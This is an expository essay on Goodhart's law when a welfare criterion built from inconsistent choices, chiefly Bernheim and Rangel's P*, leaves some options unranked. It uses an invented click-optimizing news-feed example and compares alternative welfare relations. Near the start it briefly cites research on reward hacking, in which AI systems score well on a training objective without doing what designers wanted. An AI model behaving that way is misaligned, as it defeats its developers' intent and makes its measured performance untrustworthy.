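# Goodhart's law when the welfare criterion ranks only some options

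## Goodhart's law and welfare criteria that leave options unranked

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. For example, a school that wants educated pupils but rewards test scores will get pupils who know the test. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an optimizer (a school, a government, a piece of software) tries to increase in place of what people care about.

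Judging that a proxy has failed requires a standard to compare it with. Most writing on Goodhart's law uses a goal that assigns a value to every possible outcome. A welfare criterion built from a person's actual choices may rank only some options, because people choose differently when they are tired, rushed or looking at a different default. An analyst who declines to guess which of the conflicting choices shows what they "really" want will leave some pairs of options unranked. No single literature covers what Goodhart's law means for those pairs. The relevant work is spread across behavioral welfare economics, the philosophy of incomparable values, and research on reward hacking, in which AI systems score well on a training objective without doing what their designers wanted.

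### The usual statement

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the standard formal version. A regulator wants a system to be in a good state, as measured by a goal function G that assigns a real number to every state. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G, so it acts on a proxy M, which also assigns every state a number. In the simplest case, the regulator permits only states where M is at least some threshold c, and raising c means optimizing harder. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

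They distinguish four ways for that to happen, which Garrabrant had first described in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In regressional Goodhart, M equals G plus a random error. States with a very high M tend to have both a high G and a large positive error, so G will usually be lower than M suggests. For example, if G and the error are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, a state with an M of 4 has an expected G of 2. Garrabrant considers this the most benign variant because picking the state with the highest M is still the right policy, even though M overstates how good that state is. It is also the only variant that affects every inexact measure.

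Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern that holds in ordinary conditions breaks at the extremes. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer raises M by a route that bypasses G, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them. Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own. The usual example, which may be apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

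All four variants compare M with a G that has a value everywhere. The regressional variant also requires G to be a quantity with a size, since "G is lower than M suggests" makes no sense otherwise. The cobra story requires only a ranking in which more cobras are worse than fewer.

Later writers have mostly kept the assumption. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces every Goodhart problem to some mistake about cause and effect, but still defines failure relative to a given utility function over the target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) contrasts the reward used in training with an unobserved true objective that assigns a value to every output a model might produce. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can in practice capture a developer's intent perfectly in a formal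 objective, which leaves open whether the developer has a complete intent to capture.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* is a partial exception. In the model Neth discusses, a state of the world is a list of features, resources are limited, and the proxy counts some features and ignores others. Maximizing the proxy then drives every ignored feature to its minimum, because any resources left there could have gone to a feature that counts. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications ends up with no significance per paper. Whether this is bad depends on what matters. Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds when some ignored feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state.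 Neth points out that this requires only an order of states, which "need not be complete".

So at least one Goodhart result holds without a G defined everywhere, though this is because Actual Balance requires exactly the rankings the result depends on. If the order leaves even one of those stripped-down states unranked against the present one, Actual Balance fails and the result no longer applies.

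### Steiner's objection

Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a 2021 sequence of posts about machines that learn human values, rejects the usual assumption that people have a G. Steiner argues that a person's values have to be inferred, and that the inference depends on decisions that the facts about the person don't settle: which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person gives different answers at different times, and how to extend the inferred preferences to situations the person has never met. Different decisions can lead to very different values, and no one way of deciding is privileged. A designer guided by the usual form of Goodhart's law can therefore only conclude that every design will fail, since none will match a G that nobody can find. Steiner wants a version of the law that doesn't assume a unique standard, and the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, allows several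 different accounts of the same person's wants to coexist.

Readers objected in the comments. One agreed that preferences vary with surroundings but didn't see the harm. This reader suggested working out what the person coherently prefers in each environment, then asking which environment the person would like to be in, but noted that the answer may depend on the environment in which one asks. Steiner replied that people aren't consistent enough to have a utility function even within one environment.

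A different commenter made what seems to me the more serious reply, though it needs some care.

Goodhart's law works as an impossibility argument, so someone making it can assume anything that makes the optimizer's task easier, including that a true G exists. If proxies go wrong even then, removing G won't fix them, and the problem becomes worse or at least different.

This holds up as a warning against careless optimization, but it is much less useful to someone who must decide whether a particular proxy failed, given a particular outcome. That person needs a standard for judging the outcome, and a G assumed for the sake of argument doesn't provide one, because one assumed G may count the outcome as a success and another as a disaster. Steiner gave a similar answer in the thread, writing that the big question is how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard for judging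 results. The commenter agreed that this question remained. The blogger nostalgebraist adds that explaining why Goodhart effects are bad always involves claiming that the results got worse, which requires a standard, and that any such standard has Goodhart problems of its own.

### Rankings with gaps

Some options can still be ranked without G. If a person never picks y when x is available, whether calm or rushed, that is decent evidence that x is better for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) builds a welfare criterion on roughly this idea, using the unambiguous choice relation P*. The criterion follows a person's choices where they agree and leaves the options unranked where they conflict.

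P* is a welfare relation, a rule for which options are better for the person than which others. "Better" is strict, meaning that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x. A welfare relation is incomplete if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. A pair is unranked if the two options are different, neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

A relation is transitive if, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is also better than z. It is free of cycles if no chain of "better than" verdicts leads from an option back to itself. A strict ranking that is transitive never has cycles, but one without cycles may not be transitive. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never cycles, but it can rank x above y and y above z while leaving x and z unranked.

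If a welfare criterion has no cycles, choice from a finite set is possible because at least one option is undominated, meaning that no available option is better. We can find one by starting at any option and moving to a better one whenever one exists. Without cycles, we never revisit an option, so we must eventually reach an undominated one and stop. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen calls such an option "maximal" and stresses that it need not be best, since it may not be at least as good as every alternative. He thinks sound reasoning can properly end with a maximal option.

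An unranked pair of options is different from a tie. If x and y are equally good, a slight improvement to x makes it better than y, but if they are unranked, they can remain unranked after the same improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong.

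Philosophers dispute what this "small improvement argument" shows. John Broome and others think that one of the ordinary relations may hold between the careers, but that vagueness makes it indeterminate which one. Ruth Chang thinks the careers may be "on a par", which is a fourth relation. The dispute matters less for a relation like P*, because its gaps come from conflicts among a person's choices, and those conflicts exist whichever theory of value is right.

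### Four options and a click count

In an invented example, an app can arrange a person's news feed in four ways. S is the baseline, which results if the optimizer does nothing, and A, B and D are alternatives. The person chooses among all four in two frames, calm and hurried. A frame is a feature of the setting that can change what someone chooses without being part of the options. The proxy is the number of clicks.

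| Option | Calm utility | Hurried utility | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 30 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The utilities come from choices among lotteries within each frame. When calm, the person is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of D, so A's utility is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. When hurried, the person is indifferent between S for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B, so S's utility is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Gaps in the ranking appear even if the person chooses consistently within each frame, an assumption Steiner would doubt.

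Choices of this kind don't determine the zero point or unit of each scale, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The columns therefore can't simply be added. In the table, B totals 11 and S totals 10, so B looks better. Doubling all the hurried numbers changes nothing about how the person chooses when hurried, but B then totals 13 and S totals 15. Comparing options across the frames requires an assumption about how much a point in one is worth in the other, and the choices within each frame don't supply it.

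The only comparison that holds under every such rescaling is that one option has a higher utility than another in both frames, so the example counts an option as better only in that case. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* gives the same ranking when the choices in each frame maximize a utility function and every set of options can arise in every frame. A is then better than S, and both are better than D. B is unranked against all three, so A and B are undominated.

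An optimizer that maximizes clicks would choose D, with 20 clicks, over A, with 12, although A is better for the person in both frames. This is a violation because the proxy favours an option that the welfare relation ranks as worse. It remains a violation however calm and hurried choices are weighted. Detecting it requires only the welfare ranking of A and D, not a G covering all four options.

Moving from S to B triples clicks, raises calm utility from 5 to 9, and lowers hurried utility from 5 to 2. The welfare relation ranks neither option above the other. They are not tied either. If they were, A would rank above B, because A is one point better than S in each frame, but A and B are also unranked. The move from S to B is therefore an unranked move, meaning a change between two options that form an unranked pair.

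One could call the move harmless, since B is undominated and nothing in the person's choices consistently counts against it. One could also call it undefined, because Goodhart's law concerns divergence from a goal and the goal has no value here to diverge from. Neither answer accounts well for the fact that A was available the whole time. The person's choices support the change to A in both frames but conflict on the change to B, and the optimizer chose B because of the clicks. The remaining possibility is that this is a distinct kind of failure that the usual statement of Goodhart's law cannot describe.

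## Deriving a welfare criterion from inconsistent choices

The ranking in the news-feed example came from two columns of utilities. An analyst usually has to build the ranking from a record of what someone chose, from which options and in what circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel's procedure has five steps. The analyst lists the options, decides which features of a decision belong to the options and which to the frame, collects choices, removes those that aren't good evidence of welfare, and computes P* from the rest. The last step is mechanical, but the second and fourth require judgment, and most disputes about the method concern them.

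### Computing P*

An option can be anything a person might end up with, including a lottery or a plan for the next ten years. A menu X is a set of options available at the same time. A menu and a frame f together make a choice situation, and C(X, f) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in it. This set usually contains one option, but it can contain several if the person would accept any of them.

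Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu appears in at least one welfare-relevant situation, and that the person is willing to choose something in every such situation. The first assumption is demanding. Four options make 11 menus of two or more options, so an analyst will normally have to predict some choices with a model of the person's behaviour. Neither assumption requires the choices to be consistent with one another.

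The two relations are as follows.

- x P* y means that the person is never willing to choose y when x is also on the menu. Formally, y ∉ C(X, f) for every welfare-relevant (X, f) with x and y in X.
- x R′ y means that, when both are on the menu, the person is willing to choose y only if also willing to choose x. Formally, y ∈ C(X, f) implies x ∈ C(X, f) for every such (X, f).

P* serves as "better than" and R′ as "no worse than". If x R′ y and y R′ x, the person treats the two alike in every situation, and they count as equally good. x P* y implies x R′ y, because R′ only sets a condition on cases where the person would choose y, and there are none when x P* y.

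A more generous definition of "better than", under which x is better than y whenever x R′ y holds and y R′ x doesn't, can produce cycles. Suppose someone picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, but would accept any of the three from the full menu. Under this definition, a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. P* ranks none of these pairs, because the person is willing to choose every option from the full menu.

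### Why choice is the standard

In Bernheim and Rangel's reading of their own tradition, "x is revealed preferred to y" means only that the person picks x from {x, y}. On this reading, choices guide welfare judgments because they are choices, not because they are clues to a preference the person already has, which is how economists often treat them. A utility function summarizes behaviour, so it can't resolve conflicts within that behaviour.

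A practical reason to base welfare on choices rather than happiness is that choices can't always reveal what would make someone happiest. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who can split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He always splits it, because keeping it would make him feel guilty, though he might be happiest if somebody else forced the whole prize on him. No choice could reveal this, because he would also feel guilty about opting to have the whole prize imposed on him. But P*, the choice-based criterion, ranks the equal split above the whole prize, and someone who cares about how the man feels may think that is wrong.

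Bernheim (2016) adds that a correct model of someone's behaviour can fit opposite accounts of their welfare. For example, a person might consider the options that score above some threshold on u and pick the one with the highest s. Here u might measure how much the person likes an option and s how noticeable it is, or the other way round. Both accounts predict the same choices, but they differ on which options are good for the person.

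He also doubts that the hidden preference exists. People have many mixed feelings, and he thinks they weigh them only when they have to decide something, with weights that can depend on the setting. His reason for deferring to choice has changed a little since his paper with Rangel. It is now that choice expresses people's judgments about their own lives, which deserve respect when they are correctly informed. This makes the step at which the analyst discards misinformed choices more important.

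### What P* guarantees

In their first theorem, Bernheim and Rangel prove that if at least one step in a chain x₁ R′ x₂ R′ … R′ xₙ is also a P* step, then xₙ R′ x₁ is false, so the chain can't lead back to its start.

To prove this, suppose the chain closes into a loop, and consider the menu containing exactly the options in the loop. The first assumption guarantees that this menu occurs in some frame. Number the options so that the P* step is x₁ P* x₂. The person is unwilling to choose x₂ from this menu, because x₁ is on it. Since x₂ R′ x₃, the person would be willing to choose x₃ only if also willing to choose x₂, so the person is unwilling to choose x₃ either. The same reasoning rules out x₄, every later option, and finally x₁. The person is therefore unwilling to choose anything from the menu, which contradicts the second assumption.

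Every P* step is also an R′ step, so P* has no cycles. It also follows that a planner who moves someone only to options that are no worse, and at least once to a better one, never returns them to where they started.

A further theorem gives a reason to use P* rather than another relation. A relation overrules a choice if it ranks another option on the menu above the one the person chose. P* never overrules a welfare-relevant choice, because x P* y holds only if the person never chooses y when x is available in a welfare-relevant situation. If some other relation Q ranks x above y and P* doesn't, then there is a welfare-relevant situation in which the person would choose y with x on the menu, and Q overrules that choice. So any relation that never overrules a welfare-relevant choice contains only rankings that P* also contains. A relation that ranks nothing also never overrules a choice, but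 P* makes the most distinctions of all the relations with this property.

Bernheim later restated this as a uniqueness result. He requires a welfare relation to be free of cycles, to rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and never to overrule a welfare-relevant choice. Only P* satisfies all three requirements, because the second makes the relation include every ranking in P* and the third rules out any others. The case for P* therefore depends heavily on how bad it is to overrule a choice, since someone willing to overrule a few could rank many more pairs.

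### A three-option example

Bernheim and Rangel illustrate P* with a person who chooses as follows, with no frames involved.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

Two menus contain both a and b, and the person picks b from neither of them, so a P* b. Likewise, b P* c. But the person picks c from {a, c} and a from the full menu, so P* does not rank a against c. Using transitivity to rank a above c would overrule the person's choice of c from {a, c}.

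Both a and c are therefore undominated on the menu {a, c}, though the person only ever picks c from it. Bernheim and Rangel defend this treatment of a, which may seem too generous, with the example of a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. We can't tell from these choices alone whether the best option for the shopper is nothing or strawberry, which they choose over each alternative in the simpler decisions.

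The example also shows why the first assumption matters. Without the choice from the full menu, the record would include no choice of a over c, so P* would rank c above a and be cyclic.

### Agreement between frames

The feed example used a shortcut to P*, comparing utilities frame by frame. This works because the person never chooses y when x is available if x has the higher utility in every frame. Conversely, if x P* y and every menu occurs in every frame, the person rejects y from {x, y} in each frame, so x must have the higher utility there.

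In Bernheim's example, a man has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60 depending on the frame. Using the tickets is then better for him than receiving $49 and worse than receiving $61, but P* doesn't rank using them against receiving $55.

The shortcut isn't always available, because some menus may never occur in some frames. If the frames are dates, for example, nobody can choose today what to consume yesterday.

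### Separating options from frames

An analyst could include any feature of a decision in the description of the options. An analyst who includes every feature will treat "layout A, chosen on Tuesday evening" and "layout A, chosen on Wednesday morning" as different options. Choices will then never conflict, but they also won't be a guide to any other decision.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option's features from frames by asking what would change if a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. Features that no longer apply when the planner decides, such as the time at which the person decides, are frames. Hunger during a meal affects the meal, so they would include it in the option, which should specify what the person eats when hungry and what they eat when not. Bernheim would also ask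 people whether they care about a feature, which he thinks is much easier to find out than how much they care.

In the feed example, being hurried while choosing a layout is a frame, but being hurried while reading the feed is part of the experience. Someone who likes B on slow mornings and A on busy ones isn't inconsistent. If the two columns of utilities record this kind of preference, the options should be plans such as "B on slow mornings, A on busy ones", which removes the conflict. So a gap in P* may only mean that the analyst described the options badly.

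### Discarding misinformed choices

American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude such a choice from the welfare-relevant set because the pedestrian misperceived the options. They allow evidence from psychology and neuroscience to help identify these cases. For example, suppose someone chooses one option when all the information is spoken and another when part of it is written. If the room was dark, the choice based on the spoken description is the better guide to their welfare.

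An objection to the fourth step is that calling a choice a mistake seems to require knowing what the person really wanted, which would reintroduce the hidden preference that P* was supposed to do without. Bernheim concedes that common definitions of a mistake are circular in this way, because they identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes a related criticism of behavioural welfare economics in general.

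Bernheim's answer is to define mistakes without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would choose something else from the same menu without the misunderstanding. For example, a woman must pick a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers, and takes the yellow one expecting bananas. If she would take the red box after another look, her choice was a mistake. If she would still take the yellow one, her choice wasn't a mistake, even though she misremembered what was in it. Regret alone doesn't show that she made a mistake, since "I wish I had taken the apples" may only mean that she has changed her mind. Better evidence would be "I thought these were bananas", which identifies what she got wrong.

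He applies the same test to investments. One asset starts at $10 and grows 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. Their payoffs differ by only a few cents, so someone who would pay more for one than the other is choosing inconsistently. That alone doesn't show which choice to discard, since the two descriptions might just draw attention to different things. But if the person also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to discard the choices about the first asset and keep those about the second.

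This standard is stricter than the one much of the field has used. In a well-known study of sales tax, Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes the tax, and they treated purchases made when the label left it out as mistakes. Bernheim objects that, in their own survey, shoppers knew about the tax. They may have forgotten it in the store, but that would need evidence.

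I think this reply does break the circle, because an analyst can often check what someone believed about a box or an interest rate without knowing what they wanted. It still leaves plenty of room for judgment, since a hurried person always overlooks something and the definition doesn't say how much is too much. In the feed example, the analyst has a reason to look further if someone rejects B in a hurry and can't say what B would show them, but should keep the choice if the person describes B correctly and still rejects it. The wider dispute has continued. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's approach, which focuses on people's opportunities, has limitations too.

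Other, seemingly simpler rules for discarding choices have problems. One rule is to follow whatever the person chooses most often. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there is no obvious way to count, since an analyst can always split one frame into several. People may also decide best in a frame that is rare. Another rule is to keep only choices between two options, on the grounds that people understand them better, but in the three-option example those choices produce a cycle.

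### Choices about choices

A reader of Steiner's posts suggested asking people which environment they would like to be in. Similarly, an analyst could ask the person in the feed example whether their calm choice or their hurried one should count.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that when a person says which of their conflicting choices should count, that answer is itself another choice, made in a frame of its own. Suppose someone picks x over y at the moment of enjoying it, but picked y over x the day before. They would have to decide which choice should count the day before or earlier, so they would again be choosing at a distance from the reward, as they were when they picked y. Their decision therefore isn't neutral evidence about whether distance helps. One could ask whether to trust that answer, and then whether to trust the next, but there is no natural place to stop, and the answers may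 contradict each other at every level.

An analyst can still give the answer priority and discard the choice that conflicts with it. But then the analyst has decided that this kind of choice outranks the other, which the person's choices didn't establish.

### Adding and removing choices

Adding the answer to the evidence doesn't help either. For x P* y to hold, no welfare-relevant choice may go to y when x is available. An additional choice can violate this condition but can't undo an earlier violation. Adding choices can therefore remove P* rankings but never create them, and the reverse is true of discarding choices.

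In the feed example, an analyst who discards the hurried choices gets the complete ranking B, A, S, D, while one who discards the calm choices gets A, S, D, B. The move from S to B is an improvement under the first ranking and a violation under the second, so an analyst who wants to clear or condemn the proxy needs only a reason to discard the right half of the data. Choosing D over A is a violation under both rankings, as it was with all the choices included. Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking how welfare conclusions change when doubtful choices are included or excluded, and here that check would immediately show that the verdict on the move from S to B depends on which choices are discarded.

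The rule about adding and removing choices assumes that every menu occurs. If some menus are missing, two options may never appear together, or the person may always have picked a third option when they did. Both x P* y and y P* x would then hold trivially. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, avoid this by also requiring for x P* y that the person sometimes chose x when y was available. Discarding choices can then remove a ranking if it removes the only occasions on which the person chose x over y.

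### Two alternatives to P*

Other economists have proposed relations that are more willing to overrule choices. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that the person has a complete and transitive true preference, and that conflicts come from mistakes in acting on it. The data are choices between pairs. If someone picks x over y on some occasions and y over x on others, the two count as indifferent. The transitive core then checks each pair against every third option. It ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option z,

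- whenever z is at least as good as x, z is also at least as good as y, and
- whenever y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

Comparing two options with a third can reveal a difference that comparing them directly misses. Suppose that someone can't notice utility differences of 1 or less, and that x, y and z have utilities of 5, 4.6 and 3.8. The person is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but notices that x is better than z. The core therefore ranks x above y. Nishimura proves that in models of this kind, the core recovers the whole utility ranking if utilities vary continuously and over a wide enough range.

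It is also the only rule that meets six conditions. The rule must never add a ranking that the observed choices don't contain, and must keep any observed ranking that isn't part of a cycle. Renaming the options must not matter, and reversing every observed preference must reverse every conclusion. The other two conditions concern consistency between smaller and larger sets of data.

In the feed example, the calm and hurried choices conflict wherever B is involved, so B counts as indifferent to everything. A is clearly better than S but B isn't, so the core ranks A above B. It ranks B above D by similar reasoning, which leaves only S and B unranked. These rankings seem hard to justify here, because the core treats the conflict as if the person could barely tell A and B apart, when in fact they always pick B when calm and A when hurried.

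In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester look for the complete ranking closest to the observed choices. For each candidate ranking and each observed choice, they count the options on the menu that rank above the chosen one. They weight these counts by how often each choice occurs, add them up, and pick the ranking with the smallest total.

One of their examples adds frequencies to the pattern of choices in the a, b, c example. Choices of c from {a, c} and of a from {a, b} each make up 45% of the observations, while choices of b from {b, c} and of a from the full menu each make up 5%. The ranking c, a, b has a total of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, because in each of the two rare choices the person passes over one higher-ranked option. Every other ranking puts a above c or b above a, so its total is at least 0.45. The ranking with the lowest total therefore puts c above b,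 although the person never chooses c when b is available and P* ranks b above c.

Overruling choices in this way makes sense if those choices are random mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus containing both. Many standard models of random error meet this condition. The condition can fail when people overlook good options, and the method helps little when the conflict comes from frames. If the person in the feed example faces each pair of layouts equally often, the closest ranking puts B first when they are calm for 60% of the choices and last when they are calm for 40%.

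| Relation | Ranking | Moving from S to B | Moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | A over S over D, with B unranked against each | unranked | unranked |
| Transitive core | A over both S and B, and both over D | unranked | worse |
| Closest ranking, 60% calm | B, A, S, D | better | better |
| Closest ranking, 40% calm | A, S, D, B | worse | worse |

The core has a practical advantage when many menus are missing. Bouacida and Martin computed both relations from the grocery purchases of 1,193 people living alone. The core never had a cycle, while P* had one for about 19% of these people. An analyst whose data has many missing menus can't rely on the first theorem and has to check P* for cycles before using it to judge a proxy.

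## Measuring how much the criterion leaves unranked

A welfare relation can show that a proxy has failed only if it ranks the options involved. If a person's choices conflicted over every pair of options, P* would rank nothing and no proxy could violate it. Whether P* ranks enough options to be useful depends on how people actually choose.

We can count the pairs that P* ranks or the undominated options on a menu. In the news-feed example, P* ranks three of the six pairs and leaves two of the four layouts undominated. The first count can be the same for two people while the second differs, as in an example adapted from Bouacida and Martin. Two people each waver between green tea and black tea. One always prefers coffee to either tea, and the other always prefers either tea to coffee. P* ranks two of the three pairs for both people, but it leaves one undominated drink for the coffee drinker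 and two for the tea drinker. Missing rankings among the best options matter most to someone choosing from a menu.

### Students and shoppers

Bouacida and Martin, who found the cycles in grocery purchases, also applied P* to an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti in which 102 students chose how to receive €48 in instalments over nine months. The payments could rise, fall, stay level or jump at the end. Four plans had two instalments and four had three. Each student chose from all 11 menus in each set, making 22 choices.

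The grocery data run from 2004 to 2013. Bouacida and Martin grouped each person's monthly purchases into six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food, which gave 120 monthly bundles per person. They defined each month's menu as those of the person's 120 bundles that the person could have bought with that month's spending.

People counted as inconsistent if ranking each option they chose above the others on the same menu produced a cycle. The last four rows of the table cover only these people.

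| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 1,193 |
| Share who chose inconsistently | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs that P* ranks | 80% | 99.2% |
| Undominated options per menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Selten's index, named after the economist Reinhard Selten, measures how accurately a theory predicts choices, with a deduction for vagueness. It equals r − a, where r is the share of choices the theory predicts correctly and a is the share of the available options that it allows. A theory that allows every option is never wrong, but it scores 0. Here the theory predicts that the person picks an undominated option. This is always correct for the choices used to build P*, so r is 1 and the index depends only on the share of options that are undominated.

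The index is highest when exactly one option is undominated, and this maximum rises with the size of the menu, from 0.5 with two options to 0.75 with four. The students' menus were small, so their maximum averages only 0.58. The shoppers' 0.95 looks much better than the students' 0.46 mainly because the shoppers had larger menus.

The student results are good evidence that P* can rank most pairs even when people are inconsistent. Each pair of plans appeared on four menus, so the students had several chances to contradict themselves. Of the inconsistent students, 52% had only one unranked pair out of 12, though 9% had at least half of their pairs unranked.

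The grocery figure of 99.2% is high partly because the shoppers rarely had the chance to contradict themselves. Two monthly bundles can conflict only if the person could have afforded each one in the month they bought the other. If prices don't change and someone spends $300 in May and $200 in June, they could have bought the June bundle in May, but not the May bundle in June. P* then ranks the May bundle above the June bundle from the May choice alone. On average, P* left about 58 of each shopper's 7,140 pairs unranked. Bouacida and Martin's counts imply that about 29 of these were conflicts, and that in the other 29 neither bundle was affordable when the person bought the other.

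Neither data set was designed to provoke conflicts between frames. Bouacida and Martin say that P* might rank fewer pairs when someone manipulates the framing more actively. An app that tests many versions of its screens may do this.

### Small disagreements and large sets of optima

An allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. In *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2014) shows that if people's choices vary even slightly with the frame, every allocation in a society can be Pareto optimal, in which case the criterion gives no basis for choosing among them.

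An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben each have some money and some bread. Ana values a loaf at $1.00 and Ben values it at $1.01, however much bread or money they have. Ben should therefore buy bread from Ana until she runs out of bread or he runs out of money. Only the allocations where she has no bread or he has no money are Pareto optimal.

Now let each person's valuation vary by two cents in either direction, depending on the frame. Ben will pay at most 99 cents in his least favourable frame, while Ana wants at least $1.02 in hers, so no price makes the trade better for both in every frame. Ana can't buy from Ben either, since she will pay at most 98 cents in her least favourable frame and he wants at least $1.03 in his. The valuations don't depend on who has what, so every allocation is Pareto optimal.

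People's valuations usually change with quantities, so some allocations are ruled out. But Mandler (2008), in a working paper with the same title, explains why many remain. Each person has a range of prices at which some of their frames support buying and others support selling. If everyone's ranges overlap, no trade is an unambiguous improvement. Moving a few goods between people changes the ranges only slightly, so they still overlap and the new allocation is also optimal. With two people and two goods, the optimal allocations fill a region, whereas with ordinary preferences they form a curve. A small distortion, such as a little pollution, then calls for no policy response, because the allocation typically remains optimal.

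Mandler's *The Trouble with Welfare Economics* (2025) extends the criticism to public goods. People put a lower value on gaining some amount of a public good than on losing the same amount, so a wide range of quantities counts as optimal.

Bernheim and Rangel replied to an earlier draft of Mandler's argument in 2008. They prove that as people's choices converge to those that maximize a continuous utility function, the undominated options converge to the options with the highest utility, and the Pareto optimal allocations converge to the standard ones. The proof assumes that the set of possible options is compact, which for bundles of goods means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. They aren't troubled that the optimal allocations fill a region, because the region is thin when the inconsistencies in people's choices are small.

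Both results can hold because Mandler's concerns a fixed amount of variation, while Bernheim and Rangel's concerns variation that shrinks to zero. If Ana's and Ben's valuations vary by 0.4 cents, Ana never wants more than $1.004 for a loaf and Ben will always pay at least $1.006. A sale at $1.005 is then better for both in every frame, and most allocations stop being optimal. Whether P* can rank the trade depends on how the variation compares with the one-cent gain from trading a loaf. A two-cent variation is larger than that gain, though small compared with the price of bread.

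The dimension of a set also says nothing about its width. A strip of land one millimetre wide is as two-dimensional as a field.

The example also shows that a large number of unranked options may not matter much. With two cents of variation, every allocation is optimal, but at the original valuations the worst of them wastes only one cent for each loaf that should have changed hands. Unranked options can matter more when the frames disagree strongly, as they do about layout B in the feed example.

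### Measuring a gap in money

To find out how much is at stake in a gap, an analyst can ask how much money would close it. Economists already do something similar for price changes. The compensating variation of a price rise is the payment that leaves a person exactly as well off as before. Bernheim and Rangel replace this single payment with two:

- CV-A is the level above which a payment is unambiguously enough. With any larger payment, P* ranks whatever the person chooses after the change above what they chose before it.
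- CV-B is the level below which a payment is unambiguously too little. With any smaller payment, P* ranks the earlier choice above the later one.

Payments between CV-B and CV-A leave the two situations unranked, at least in simple cases like the following one.

Suppose someone has y in money left after buying z units of electricity, and their utility is y + d(10z − z²/2). The number d depends on the frame and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, but it equals 1 whenever the person actually buys electricity. The price per unit rises from 2 to 4.

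One more unit of electricity is worth d(10 − z) to this person. When d is 1, they buy electricity until 10 − z equals the price, so they buy 8 units at the old price and 6 at the new one. Their spending rises from 16 to 24, which costs them 8. They also lose two units of electricity, which are worth 6d because 10z − z²/2 falls from 48 to 42. The total loss is 8 + 6d.

The compensation required is 17 when d is 1.5 and 11 when d is 0.5, so CV-A is 17 and CV-B is 11. A standard analysis would use the d at which the person buys and report a loss of 14. But a payment of 14 leaves the person worse off if d is 1.5 and better off if d is 0.5, so P* doesn't rank the outcome against the original situation.

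The gap here is 6 wide. If d ranged only from 0.75 to 1.25, the limits would be 12.5 and 15.5, and the gap would be half as wide. As the range of d shrinks around 1, both limits approach the standard answer of 14. Bernheim and Rangel prove this convergence in general.

In the feed example, the person prefers S to B when hurried, so an analyst could similarly ask what discount on the app's subscription would make them accept B. A ten-cent discount would suggest a minor gap, while refusal at any discount would suggest a serious conflict. To find out, the analyst would need to observe choices between layouts offered at different prices, or have a model that predicts those choices.

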